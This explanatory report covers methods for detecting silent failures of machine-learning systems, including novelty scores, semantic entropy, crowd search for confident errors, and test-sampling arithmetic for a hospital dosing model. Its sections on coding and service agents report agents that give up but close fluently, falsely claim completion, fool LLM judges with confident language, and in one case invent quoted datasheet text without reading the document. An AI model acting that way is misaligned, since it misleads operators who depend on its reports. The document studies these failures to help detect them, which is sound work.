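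They tested this on ImageNet, giving equal weight to the error rate on accepted familiar photographs and the share of unfamiliar ones accepted. When the unfamiliar photographs closely resembled the familiar ones, confidence alone scored 17.47%, where lower is better. SIRC with GradNorm as its second score got 16.99%, and the weighted sum with the learned ratio got 6.37%. Li and colleagues gained least on similar images, so this suggests that the weakness is more in the usual novelty scores than in using two scores. But half of the unlabelled images were unfamiliar, and they came from the same collection as the test images. A hospital that sees one unfamiliar patient a month would have far less data to learn from.

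The same experiments also show that tuning on test data can hide a method's weakness. With a ratio learned from known unfamiliar images, SIRC scored 6.59% when Franc, Paplham and Prusa tuned its settings on the test images, but 13.24% with settings available beforehand. The weighted sum's score rose only from 5.88% to 6.10%.

### Changing the training instead

Li and colleagues also trained the network differently, using a method called SURE+. It blends pairs of training photographs, mixes in texture images, and averages the network's weights during training. It also favours solutions where small changes to the weights matter little. The table shows F1 on CIFAR-100.

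| Training and rule | Similar images | Very different images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, confidence alone | 67.42 | 57.03 |
| Standard, best pair | 67.67 | 59.16 |
| SURE+, confidence alone | 70.67 | 61.35 |
| SURE+, best pair | 70.76 | 64.76 |

Changing the training alone helped more than adding a second score alone. Part of the gain came from fewer errors, since accuracy on familiar photographs rose from 77.32% to 81.66%. The confidence score also became better at detecting unfamiliar images, and its AUROC for very different images rose from 0.793 to 0.830. Adding a second score to SURE+ still raised F1 by 3.4 points when the unfamiliar images were very different.

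The advantage was less clear for DINOv3, a much larger network that Li and colleagues fine-tuned on ImageNet. With similar images, SURE+ reduced the area for confidence alone from 168.33 to 156.00, but adding ReAct to the standard network reduced it to 146.42. PixMix, another training method, had the lowest area (139.82) when paired with Mahalanobis distance. SURE+ also requires retraining or fine-tuning, which a hospital may be unable to do with a model it has bought. The hospital can still add a second score if the supplier gives it access to the features.

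### Later tests, and tests on text

In the closest later test, adding distance to confidence made error detection worse. Gogulapati trained a network on CIFAR-10 and used a small statistical model, fitted on 1,000 separate photographs, to combine three signals: confidence, how spread out the probabilities were, and the distance to the average features of the chosen class. Adding distance to the other two signals lowered the AUROC for ranking errors from 0.924 to 0.881.

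Adding distance did the most damage among the highest-ranked outputs, the ones a hospital would most want to trust. The 5,000 highest-ranked of the 10,000 test photographs included 8 errors without distance in the combination and 34 with it. With a 5% limit on the error rate and 1,000 calibration photographs, adding distance reduced the share of outputs accepted from 84.8% to 80.6%. With only 250 calibration photographs, no threshold for the combination with distance met the limit.

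This shows that adding a second score can make a rule worse in practice. It is consistent with Li and colleagues' proof, because Gogulapati fixed the combination before seeing the test images. The experiment trained only one network, used a very simple distance and included no unfamiliar images, so it did not test distance on the errors that distance is best suited to catch.

Results on text are mixed too. *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts* (Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues, 2025) combined confidence with a measure of how densely the training data surround a new text. In the table, a score of 0 means the method did no better than rejecting outputs at random, and 1 means it rejected errors perfectly.

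| Task | Confidence | Density | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis from outpatient visits | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| Predicting patients' deaths | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Detecting anxiety from descriptions | −0.29 | −0.06 | −0.20 |

The combined score beat both individual scores on outpatient diagnosis but did no better than density alone when the task was predicting deaths. For anxiety, it did worse than density alone, although the margins of error were wide and all three scores did worse than random rejection.

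Khallaf and Sharoff (2026), in *To Predict or Not to Predict?*, trained a classifier to separate simple from complex sentences in several languages. A combination of confidence and Mahalanobis distance was consistently good at ranking errors, but plain confidence was often close to the best method. The gains from rejecting doubtful outputs shrank on new sources and languages. Rejecting outputs by distance sometimes made the remaining ones less accurate, even though a novelty score should help most on new sources.

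*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested language models that choose from a fixed list of options, for instance to identify what a customer wants. It kept distance out of the error score because a score trained on a few kinds of change tends to rate distant inputs as likely errors, even when they are easy questions on a new topic. Such a score also misses familiar-looking questions that the model confidently gets wrong. The paper used distance only to choose the threshold, with a stricter one for unfamiliar inputs, but this changed the results little. Improving the error score mattered more. With a target error rate of 10%, a learned score based on the model's uncertainty exceeded the target in 3 to 5 of 27 tests on changed data, compared with 5 to 15 for plain confidence.

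## Failures in which both input and output look normal

If a nurse types a 7 kg child's weight as 70 kg, checking both confidence and distance would still miss the error, because the recorded weight and the recommended dose are both normal for an adult.

### What the output adds to the input

The dosing model always returns the same output for the same input. For any such model f with full input x,

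P(output wrong | x, f(x)) = P(output wrong | x)

Anyone who has x and the model can work out f(x), so the output contains no information about the right answer that x lacked.

Outputs still help in practice because detectors describe inputs imperfectly. Suppose a bug doubles the dose for patients between 70.0 and 70.9 kg, which affects 100 of the 1,000 patients weighing 70 to 80 kg. A detector that records weight only in ten-kilogram groups can only estimate a 10% chance of a wrong dose for each of the 1,000. Adding the dose separates the 100 patients on about 700 mg from the 900 on 355 to 400 mg. A detector with exact weights could learn to separate them without the dose. Distance scores for photographs lose far more detail because they reduce thousands of pixels to one number, and the output can restore some of that detail.

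The mistyped weight is different because there is no missing detail to restore that would distinguish it from a correct one. If one in 10,000 recorded weights of 70 kg belongs to a child whose weight was mistyped, any threshold that flags the child also flags 9,999 adults.

To find this error, the hospital needs outside information, such as a date of birth, a second weighing or a pharmacist's observation of the patient. A second dosing model wouldn't help, because it would also receive 70 kg as the weight. Alarms based on models' disagreement over a batch would miss the error for the same reason.

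When the input contains the answer, a second model or a person can catch the first model's error without new data. If a photograph clearly shows a white dog and the model returns "cat", anyone who looks at the photograph will see the error. The difficulty is deciding which of thousands of confident outputs to check.

### Paying people to find confident errors

Random checks are a slow way to find rare errors. Suppose one web page in 1,000 contains hate speech, and a classifier correctly classifies 95% of both hateful and harmless pages. Reviewers would have to read about 20,000 pages to find one hateful page that the classifier had passed as harmless. They would also find about 1,000 harmless pages that it had flagged as hateful.

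In *Beat the Machine* (2011), Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost paid online workers to look for such errors instead. Workers submitted web pages that they expected a classifier to get wrong, and trusted judges decided whether it had. In the first version, workers waited up to a few hours for a verdict and couldn't tell whether their approach was working. The second version showed them the classifier's answer immediately, but they mostly submitted harmless pages that it misclassified as hateful, which were easier to find. Some workers cheated by submitting random pages and insisting that the classifier was wrong.

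The final version gave each type of error its own task and paid more, up to 50 cents, for errors the model made with higher confidence. Attenberg and colleagues compared it with a common quality check, in which reviewers inspect equal numbers of pages from each range of confidence scores.

| Classifier | Errors among inspected pages | Errors among workers' submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |
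| Adult content | 16% | More than 25% |

The original classifier had assigned 100% confidence to about a quarter of the errors that workers found, whereas most errors from the quality check were near its decision threshold. Attenberg and colleagues also trained a new classifier on the workers' cases. Within that set, it separated offensive from harmless pages well, but it did poorly on errors from the quality check. This suggests that the workers had found whole types of page that the original classifier missed, and that the two methods find different errors.

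The percentages overstate how efficiently workers found failures, because workers saw the classifier's answer before deciding whether to submit a page, and the pages they tried and dropped aren't counted. The 27% also doesn't measure the error rate on ordinary pages, since workers were looking for failures.

Later projects kept the idea of a contest. *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* describes a public challenge in 2020 that rewarded people for finding images that classifiers got wrong. In *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models*, workers get more guidance. They see simple rules that approximate how the model makes its confident predictions and are challenged to find exceptions.

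### Guided search with a limited number of labels

Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, leave the choice of cases to an algorithm and ask people only for the right answers. The search covers outputs of one class above a confidence threshold, and it has two stages:

1. Divide the cases into groups with similar features and similar confidence, each with a short description.
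2. Have someone label one case from each group, then keep choosing the group that looks most promising, until the labelling budget runs out.

The second stage uses a bandit algorithm, a method for choosing repeatedly among options whose payoffs are unknown. Leaving out labelling costs and an adjustment for groups that are running out of cases, each group's score is

share of errors so far + √(2 × ln(all checks) / checks in this group)

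The second term is larger for groups that staff have rarely checked. Suppose staff have found 4 errors in 10 checks of group A and none in 2 checks of group B. The scores are 0.4 + 0.70 = 1.10 for A and 0 + 1.58 = 1.58 for B, so the next check goes to B. If three more checks of B find no errors, B's score drops to 1.04 and A's rises to 1.14, so the next check goes to A.

In one test, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of black dogs and non-black cats. It learned to rely on colour and confidently classified white dogs as cats. The guided search checked many images from groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs, and few of white cats, which the classifier usually got right. When limited to checking 20% of the confident cases, the search did better than checking cases at random, checking the least confident ones, or checking those furthest from the training data. It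 did so without access to the training data, which the distance methods had.

Grouping by features and confidence together also concentrated the errors in fewer groups than using either alone. This supports combining inputs and outputs, but labels were still needed to identify which groups contained errors. The search also counts every error equally, so it can use much of its budget finding more white chihuahuas after the first few have revealed the fault.

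Lakkaraju and colleagues assume that errors cluster instead of occurring at random, and that the recorded features can distinguish the clusters. Without the second assumption, they say, no algorithm would beat blind search. The child's mistyped record does not meet that assumption because it is identical to an adult's. In three of the four datasets they tested, the researchers had created the errors by removing whole subgroups from the training data, which made clustering likely.

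### Asking a language model the same question several times

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Several answers then give information about the model that one answer doesn't. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used this to look for wrong answers without labels:

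1. Ask the model the same question ten times.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one meaning.
3. Measure how widely the answers are spread over the groups.

semantic entropy = −sum over meanings of [p(meaning) × ln p(meaning)]

In the simplest version, p is the share of answers with that meaning. Suppose a model is asked ten times which protein a drug targets. If six answers name one protein and four name another, the entropy is 0.67. If all ten agree, it is 0.

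Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 for detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed from the exact wording and 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true. The method sometimes raises false alarms, for example when some answers give a full date and others only the year.

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect errors that change from one attempt to the next, and they say it doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong. If a language model wrongly recommends a 700 mg dose for a 70 kg patient all ten times it is asked, the entropy is 0, as it would be if all ten answers were correct.

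*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this matters by separating errors that a model repeated in all 15 extra samples from errors that varied. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, on science questions.

| Method | Errors that vary | Errors repeated every time |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.882 | 0.461 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.763 | 0.625 |
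| Classifier trained on the model's internal features | 0.925 | 0.792 |
| The same, plus features from a second model | 0.941 | 0.866 |

When a model gives the same wrong answer in nearly every sample, semantic entropy can't do much better than chance at telling that answer from a correct one. The entropy of these repeated errors is about zero by definition, and correct answers can't score below zero. Rewording the question would catch some of these errors, but not those the model repeats when the wording changes.

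A second model helped because the models often made different mistakes. On some questions, one model repeated the same error every time, but a larger model from another developer did the same on only 9.6% of them. However, both trained classifiers in the table need labelled answers. Tan and colleagues found that larger models made fewer errors that varied between attempts, but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more. They tested models from 2024, so the trend may not hold for current ones.

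### Coding agents that repeat the same mistake

A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs programs until it submits a change to the code. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) gave four models 50 real bug reports from open-source Python projects and ran each model five times on every bug. The last column counts the bugs for which a model submitted a fix in all five runs and every fix failed the project's tests.

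| Model | Runs with a submission | Runs that fixed the bug | Bugs with five wrong fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 7 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 of 50 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 of 50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 of 50 |

GPT-5 always finished its work, so an operator who checked only for completion would have missed all of its failures. Rerunning it wouldn't have revealed most of them either, since the 19 bugs account for 68% of its failed runs.

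The five wrong fixes for a bug were often similar. For GPT-5, their text overlapped by 0.27 on average, compared with 0.01 for fixes to different bugs. This comparison exaggerates the similarity, because any two fixes to the same bug tend to change the same files. In one clear case of misunderstanding, a program was converting a type of data when it shouldn't, and the right fix was to delete the conversion. In all five runs, Claude kept the conversion and added a warning. GPT-5 misread the bug report in the same way.

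A second model would therefore catch only some of these errors. For seven bugs, at least three of the four models each produced five wrong fixes, while for 16 others only one model did. Changing the instructions didn't help much. When Mehta had GPT-5 write a failing test before editing the code, its success rate stayed at 44%, although the number of bugs with five wrong fixes fell from 19 to 16.

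### Results for newer agents

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested ten models much stronger than GPT-5, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 280 series of 20 coding requests. Each request built on the code the agent had left after the previous one, and nobody told the agent whether that code worked. On average, the agents completed 95% of individual requests but only 51% of whole series. Opus 5.5 completed the most series, at 67%.

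That drop doesn't by itself show that hidden mistakes spread, because 20 independent requests that each had a 95% chance of success would all succeed only 36% of the time. The 51% is higher partly because an agent can repair an earlier mistake before the end. Better evidence is that a request failed about twice as often when the existing code contained an undetected mistake, even though Cuadron and Gupta counted only failures of the new request's own tests.

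The agents were also poor reviewers. When asked whether a finished piece of code was correct, they were right 53% of the time. Telling the agents only that the work had failed, then letting them try one repair, raised the share of completed series from 51% to 59%. However, the repairs also broke working code in some series.

In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem when agents did the whole job in one session. They asked ten agents to build a software feature and then extend it in stages. The agents passed 62.7% of first stages but completed only 28.5% of features. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one, the log contained no sign that the agent had recognized the earlier error.

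After a failed stage, the agents passed the tests for new behaviour in the next stage 22.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% after a successful one. Harder features probably explain part of this gap, since they would cause failures at both stages. The rates in both studies show that undetected mistakes remain common, but not how much newer models have improved on GPT-5, because neither study used the same tasks as Mehta.

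Tests that the agent can't see provide the outside information in all three studies, but they catch only the faults they test for. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,030 runs of agents built on GPT-4o-mini, an older model. It reports 170 confirmed cases in which the code passed its functional tests but had a security flaw. In one example, the agent added a length check but left a command that an attacker could exploit. The code passed because the tests used only harmless inputs. Bai and colleagues manually reviewed only code that automatic security checks had flagged, so there may have been more than 170 cases.

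### Comparing an agent's steps with successful runs

Many agents do work that has no tests. An operator could ask another language model to judge each run, but Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, found that such judges often accept confident closing language as evidence of success. On customer-service tasks, no judge exceeded an AUROC of 0.65 at distinguishing agents' false claims of completion from true ones, while a simple detector based on word frequencies reached 0.83.

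Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, examined the model's internals instead. Their benchmark, SILENT-Bench, contains runs of agents handling airline and retail requests. A run succeeds if the database ends up in the right state. Most failures are omissions, in which the agent gives up early and ends with a fluent reply.

Their detector records the model's internal features just before each step. It computes the average and standard deviation of each feature over successful runs, then scores a new step by

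z = √(average over features of [(feature − its average) / its standard deviation]²)

If two features are 3 and 1 standard deviations from their averages, z is √((9 + 1) / 2) = 2.24. A run's score is the highest z among its steps, so one unusual step is enough to raise an alarm.

Naagarajan and Streif compared this score with simpler ones on 660 runs, only 64 of which succeeded. The table gives AUROCs for detecting failed runs.

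| Score | All runs | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance of internal features | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.794 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.585 |
| Length of transcript | 0.640 | 0.740 | 0.456 |
| Distance of the text from successful runs | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.612 |
| Language model as judge | 0.433 | 0.417 | 0.521 |

On airline requests, counting an agent's steps detected failures almost as well as examining the model's internal features, because failing agents tended to take more steps. The internal features were clearly better only on retail requests. A new detector therefore needs to be compared with simple counts like this, because it may only be measuring how many steps the agent took.

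The AUROC also fell, to 0.624, when Naagarajan and Streif removed every run in which a tool had returned an error, so that the remaining failures were the hardest to see. They call their method label-free because it needs no examples of failure, but it does need runs known to have succeeded.

Even at the higher AUROC, most alerts would be false if failures were rare. If 10 of 1,000 runs failed, a threshold that flags 10% of successful runs would raise about 105 alerts, of which only 6 would be real failures, and it would miss the other 4. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using the scores to decide which runs people review first.

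### Checking how an agent reached its answer

An operator can also check whether an agent did the work that its answer depends on. Ye and Lin (2026), in *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, built agents that find values in datasheets, documents that describe electronic components. One model gave the right values without opening a datasheet and invented the source text it quoted. A software setting had stopped it from using its tools. Every answer passed a check of its values, and a person found the problem only by reading the log of tool calls.

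The values were right, so these weren't silent failures in the sense of wrong outputs, but an agent that doesn't read the datasheet can't notice if a value has changed. Ye and Lin wrote two rules that use only the log. The first flags runs in which the agent never opened any part of the document. The second flags runs in which the agent opened the document but never searched its text or extracted a table.

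To test the rules, they planted 50 failures. For each of 25 values, they ran the agent once without the tools for opening the document and once without the tools for searching it and extracting tables. They then replaced each run's answer with one that had already passed the check against the datasheet. Checking the answers caught none of these failures. The rules caught all 50 and raised no false alarms on 207 ordinary runs with correct answers.

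Ye and Lin point out that the perfect score follows from the design, because they had removed exactly the tools that the rules check for. The result shows that the rules work as intended and that a process check can catch a fault that no check of the answer could, but not what share of real failures the rules would catch. The 207 ordinary runs covered only 25 values, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 11% per value.

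In a further test, Ye and Lin made the tools return either nothing or text from the wrong datasheet. The agent answered in only 8 of 100 runs, but all 8 answers were wrong, and 6 of them accurately reported what the wrong datasheet said. The rules can't catch such a run, because the agent has opened and searched a document as it should.

Planted failures can show whether an alarm responds to a known fault and how two alarms compare on it, but whoever plants them decides how common each fault is in the test. Suppose 20 of an operator's next 100 failures come from agents that skip the document and 80 from agents that read the wrong one. The two rules would catch 20 of the 100, even though they caught all 50 failures in the test.

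## What to test, and how many cases it takes

Anyone who assembles a test set decides how common each kind of case is, as Ye and Lin did when they planted failures. Some engineers match the proportions in real use so that the test's error rate matches the one users will experience. Others deliberately collect rare and dangerous cases, because a limited number of ordinary ones may not reveal any failures.

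### Testing in proportion to real use

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) uses a system that tells dogs from cats to show why test data should have realistic proportions. The system recognizes 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and reports an accuracy of 94%. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and reports 86%. Both ran their tests correctly, but Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so a customer there would get an accuracy of (4 × 95 + 3 × 85) / 7 = 90.7%.

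Wiesbrock builds a representative test set by listing the conditions in the system's operational design domain, as coverage methods do, and adding how often each occurs. Engineers enter frequencies, such as the share of rainy days, and describe how conditions affect each other, for instance that fewer pedestrians are out in the rain. Software then computes the probability of every combination and draws test cases according to those probabilities. If three in seven photographs show dogs and a third of the dogs are black, one test image in seven should show a black dog. A test set designed to cover combinations would include about as many black dogs as yellow ones, regardless of how common each is.

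Engineers who already have a test set can sort its cases into classes, measure the accuracy in each, and average the results, weighting each class by how often it occurs in use. Both testers could have reached 90.7% this way. The weighting fails if a class that occurs in use has no test cases, and it changes the margin of error.

Wiesbrock demonstrates the modelling on a simplified railway line and plans to test it in detail on an actual AI system next. In earlier experiments that Wiesbrock cites, tests based on even rough frequencies gave better results than tests of combinations. The argument for the method is mostly arithmetic, and it holds as long as the frequencies are right.

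An accurate average can still hide a high failure rate in one group. In another of Wiesbrock's examples, a train is allowed to miss at most one person in 100 million on the tracks. Suppose it misses one light-skinned person in 10 billion and two dark-skinned people in 100 million. If the two groups are equally large, the average is about the limit, even though dark-skinned people are missed at twice the permitted rate. Wiesbrock proposes applying the limit to each group and testing each one separately. Engineers then have to test a small group more heavily than its share of real use.

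Wiesbrock also argues that a single failure helps developers little, because they can't trace it to a faulty line of code as they would in ordinary software. But a few dozen failures can reveal a cause, as with the collapsed lungs that models missed on X-rays without a chest drain. Collecting that many by random sampling is slow.

### Searching for dangerous cases

Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios for Safety Assurance*, use language models to design difficult tests for a simulated robot. The robot has to visit numbered tiles around the edge of a circular room in the right order without hitting obstacles. The generator works in a loop:

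1. A language model receives descriptions of the robot, the room and the safety requirements, and writes layouts of obstacles and tiles.
2. A second, different language model criticizes each layout, and the first one revises it.
3. A simulator runs the robot through each layout 50 times.
4. If the robot completes the task in 45 runs or fewer, collides more than 24 times, or reaches less than 75% of the tiles on average, the first model writes variations on that layout. Otherwise it writes something unlike its recent layouts.

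Hodge and colleagues compared the generator with two programs that placed obstacles at random, one using 1 to 10 obstacles and the other 5 to 10. Each method produced 512 layouts, for 25,600 runs. The robot completed 82.0% and 79.6% of its runs on the two sets of random layouts. It completed fewer runs and collided more often on the generator's layouts.

The lowest-scoring layout had a dense cluster of obstacles near the robot's starting point. In an earlier version, the robot collided 144 times in 50 runs and failed 7 of them. After a revision meant to clear a path, it collided 89 times but failed 22 runs. Engineers can act on a pattern like this, for instance by training the robot on layouts with crowded starting areas.

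The comparison favours the generator, which usually placed the maximum of 10 obstacles and 20 tiles and sometimes exceeded the obstacle limit. Crowding alone may explain some of the extra failures, so random layouts with 10 obstacles and 20 tiles would have been a fairer baseline. The loop can also count a layout as difficult when it is no harder than average, since the robot averaged about 41 successes in 50 on the first set of random layouts.

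The generator also covered less of the range of possible layouts than the random programs, and Hodge and colleagues recommend using it to supplement random tests. The failure rate on its layouts can't replace the rate from random tests, because nobody knows how often a robot in use would meet such layouts.

### Sampling from all four cells of the grid

The hospital can look for failures by running the dosing model on past patients instead of inventing cases. It sorts the results into the four cells of the grid by whether the input is unusual and whether the output is unusual for that input. This requires no labels. Here are invented shares and error rates for the four cells.

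| Cell | Share of cases | Error rate | Errors per 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary in both | 96% | 0.5% | 48 |
| Unusual input only | 2% | 5% | 10 |
| Unusual output only | 1.5% | 20% | 30 |
| Unusual in both | 0.5% | 40% | 20 |

The model makes 108 errors per 10,000 cases. The ordinary cell has by far the lowest error rate, but it holds 44% of all errors because it contains so many cases. A tester who looks only at unusual inputs can find at most 30 of the 108 errors. Adding the cases where only the output is unusual, such as 700 mg for a 70 kg patient, raises that limit to 60.

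Suppose the hospital can label 1,000 cases. A random sample would contain about 960, 20, 15 and 5 cases from the four cells, with 4.8 + 1 + 3 + 2 = 10.8 expected failures. If the hospital instead took 250 cases from each cell, it could expect 1.25 + 12.5 + 50 + 100 = 163.75 failures, about 15 times as many.

The raw error rate in the equal sample would be 16.4%, which is useless as an estimate for real patients. The hospital has to weight each cell's error rate by its share, as Wiesbrock does with dogs and cats. The standard error, the typical distance between such an estimate and the true rate, is

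√(sum over cells of [share² × p × (1 − p) / n])

where p is the cell's error rate and n is the number of labels it gets. For the equal sample, this is 0.43 percentage points. For the random sample, the standard error is √(0.0108 × 0.9892 / 1,000), or 0.33 points. The equal sample finds far more failures but measures the overall rate less precisely.

Almost all of the equal sample's uncertainty comes from the ordinary cell. Each failure among that cell's 250 cases adds 0.96/250, or 0.38 percentage points, to the estimate. The hospital has a 29% chance of finding no failures there, which would make its estimate around 0.60% instead of 1.08%.

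The next table adds two other ways to allocate the 1,000 labels. The third plan gives the most precise estimate possible, but the hospital would need to know the approximate error rates in advance. The fourth combines 600 random cases with 400 from the three unusual cells.

| Plan | Labels in each cell | Failures found | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 960, 20, 15, 5 | 11 | 0.33 |
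| Equal | 250, 250, 250, 250 | 164 | 0.43 |
| Most precise | 841, 54, 75, 30 | 34 | 0.25 |
| Combined | 576, 145, 142, 137 | 93 | 0.29 |

The most precise plan puts 84% of the labels in the ordinary cell. A hospital that wanted only to find as many failures as possible would put all 1,000 labels in the last cell and expect 400 failures, many of which might share a cause. Finding failures and measuring their rate therefore require different samples. The combined plan takes both samples and pools the results, which works well here because the hospital knows each cell's share from its unlabelled cases.

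The hospital would have to run the model on about 50,000 patients to find 250 who are unusual in both input and output. A poor reference for judging outputs would spread the errors more evenly over the cells and reduce the advantage.

Separate error rates for each cell also let the hospital recalculate the overall error rate without new labels when the mix of patients changes, as long as the error rates within the cells stay the same. For example, if the last cell grows from 0.5% to 2% of cases and the ordinary cell shrinks to 94.5%, the overall error rate rises to 1.67%.

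The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) calls for dividing each test dataset into scenarios and stating the severity of the possible harm in each. It also calls for systems that keep the risk acceptable over a range of assumptions about how often each scenario occurs. Weighting errors by severity can reverse the ranking of the cells. If an error in the last cell does ten times as much harm as one in the ordinary cell, the last cell's 20 errors per 10,000 cases do about four times as much harm as the ordinary cell's 48.

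### What a test without failures proves

Suppose the hospital tests 300 randomly chosen recommendations and all of them are right. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. The hospital can therefore be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, but a rate just under 1% is still possible. In general, after n tests without a failure, the highest plausible rate p solves

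(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

The rule assumes that the tests are independent and come from the population the claim is about. Finding no errors in 300 adults doesn't put a limit on the error rate for children, and 300 records of the same patient cover only that patient. If the hospital draws all 300 cases from the ordinary cell, it learns nothing about the other three, where most of the errors are.

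A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so the hospital would need about 475 tests to show that the error rate is below 1%.

Planning for zero failures can also reject a good model. To show that an error rate is below 2%, the hospital needs only 150 tests without a failure. But a model with a true rate of 1% would get through 150 tests without a failure only 22% of the time. Wiesbrock gives a formula for a test that allows some failures:

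n ≥ [z₁ × √(p(1 − p)) + z₂ × √(p₀(1 − p₀))]² / (p₀ − p)²

Here p₀ is the highest acceptable error rate and p is the rate the engineers expect. The values z₁ and z₂ set the risks of rejecting a good model and accepting a bad one, and each is 1.645 for a 5% risk. With p₀ at 2% and p at 1%, the hospital needs about 1,550 tests.

The number of tests soon becomes impractical for safety-critical systems. To show that a train fails to detect at most one person in a million, engineers would need three million tests without a failure. Wiesbrock suggests combining the method with simulation because labelled data are expensive, but the result then depends on how closely the simulator matches a real track.

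### Repeated and reworded questions for language models

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) separates two kinds of stability in language models: whether a model behaves the same way when given the same prompt again, and whether it does so when irrelevant details of the prompt change. A model can be stable in the first sense but not the second, for instance if it always gives the same answer until someone changes a name in the question.

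*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of stability on tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. It tested 18 models on 544 prompts, written in families of four closely related versions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and related versions, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five solved every family at least once in four tries, so their failures came from inconsistency, not a lack of ability.

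Much of that drop is expected when several answers in a row must be right. If errors were independent, a model that is right 96% of the time would get four in a row right 85% of the time, and a model that is right 98% of the time would do so 92% of the time. The lower rate, for getting every answer in a run right, is still the relevant one for an operator whose process requires that.

Kelly and colleagues started each family of prompts from one that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong in four tries, and that people would be surprised to see a model fail. The error rates therefore don't apply to easy questions in general. But the results help testers decide where to look, since visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with text.

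Repeated runs also don't count as independent tests. If ρ is the correlation between the results of two runs on the same prompt, then m runs on each of n prompts give about as much information on the overall error rate as

n × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent tests. With 250 prompts, four runs each and a correlation of 0.8, the 1,000 runs are worth about 294 tests. With a correlation of 1, they are worth only 250. Correlations can be high, as with the 19 bugs that GPT-5 failed to fix in all five of Mehta's runs. An operator who wants to know the error rate should spend the budget on more prompts, and use repeats on a smaller set to measure stability.

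### Choosing prompts by disagreement and uncertainty

Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, propose searching existing datasets for prompts on which ordinary evaluation is weak. They look for three signals:

- Reward models, which score answers during training, disagree about an answer, for example because it is helpful but unsafe.
- Groups of human annotators disagree about which answer is acceptable.
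- A language model's answers to the same prompt vary widely in meaning, which may indicate that the prompt leaves out something important.

People would then check the selected prompts and artificial prompts based on them. Developers often treat disagreement between annotators as noise and discard the examples that caused it, so this proposal would keep cases that many datasets leave out.

Bao and colleagues had language models draft prompts of this kind, screened the drafts by hand, and gave the 91 they kept to four models. One prompt asks for a film's "initial exhibition date" when the film had a festival premiere, a cinema run, an online event and a streaming release. A model should ask which date the form requires, but one entered the date of the online event. The models recognized the underlying problem and handled it properly in only 13.7% of the 364 responses, and did so partly in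 another 13.5%.

This pilot doesn't test the selection method, because the researchers started from situations they had made up instead of searching datasets for disagreement. They also dropped drafts that were too obvious, which makes a low score more likely. Language models graded the responses and, on a sample of 50, agreed with the majority of three human graders 84% of the time. Agreement was only 71% on ambiguous prompts, where the models tended to give credit for definite answers with caveats.

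A constructed example shows how selecting prompts by disagreement could help. Suppose several models answer 10,000 prompts and disagree on 500. The model under test is wrong on 150 of those 500 and on 95 of the 9,500 where the models agree. Labelling 200 of the disputed prompts would reveal about 60 errors, compared with about 5 for 200 random prompts. But labelling all 500 disputed prompts would still miss the 95 errors that the models share, which are 39% of the total. The operator needs a random sample to learn that those errors exist.

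### A procedure for testing and monitoring

The National Academies found little in the research literature, standards or engineering practice on how to evaluate machine-learning systems once they are in operation, although such systems need continuous evaluation. The hospital could use the following procedure before and after deployment:

1. Define what counts as a wrong dose, how much harm each kind of error does, and the highest acceptable error rate. Set separate limits for groups that need their own protection, such as children.
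2. Choose one score for how unusual an input is and another for how unusual an output is given its input. Base the second on past prescriptions or another source outside the model, and fix both thresholds before looking at any labels.
3. Run the model on a large set of recent patients, sort the results into the four cells, and record each cell's share.
4. Draw a random sample to measure the error rate, and calculate its size from the limit set in step 1. Ask pharmacists to work out the right dose from the full record, including the date of birth and kidney tests, without seeing the model's recommendation. They can then catch errors that the weight and dose alone would hide.
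5. Draw a second sample from the three unusual cells to find failures. Look for traits that the failures share, and confirm each suspected pattern on fresh cases, including ones the model got right.
6. Add invented cases for situations that the records don't contain, such as a new drug strength or a patient heavier than any so far. Use them to find faults, but leave them out of the error rate.
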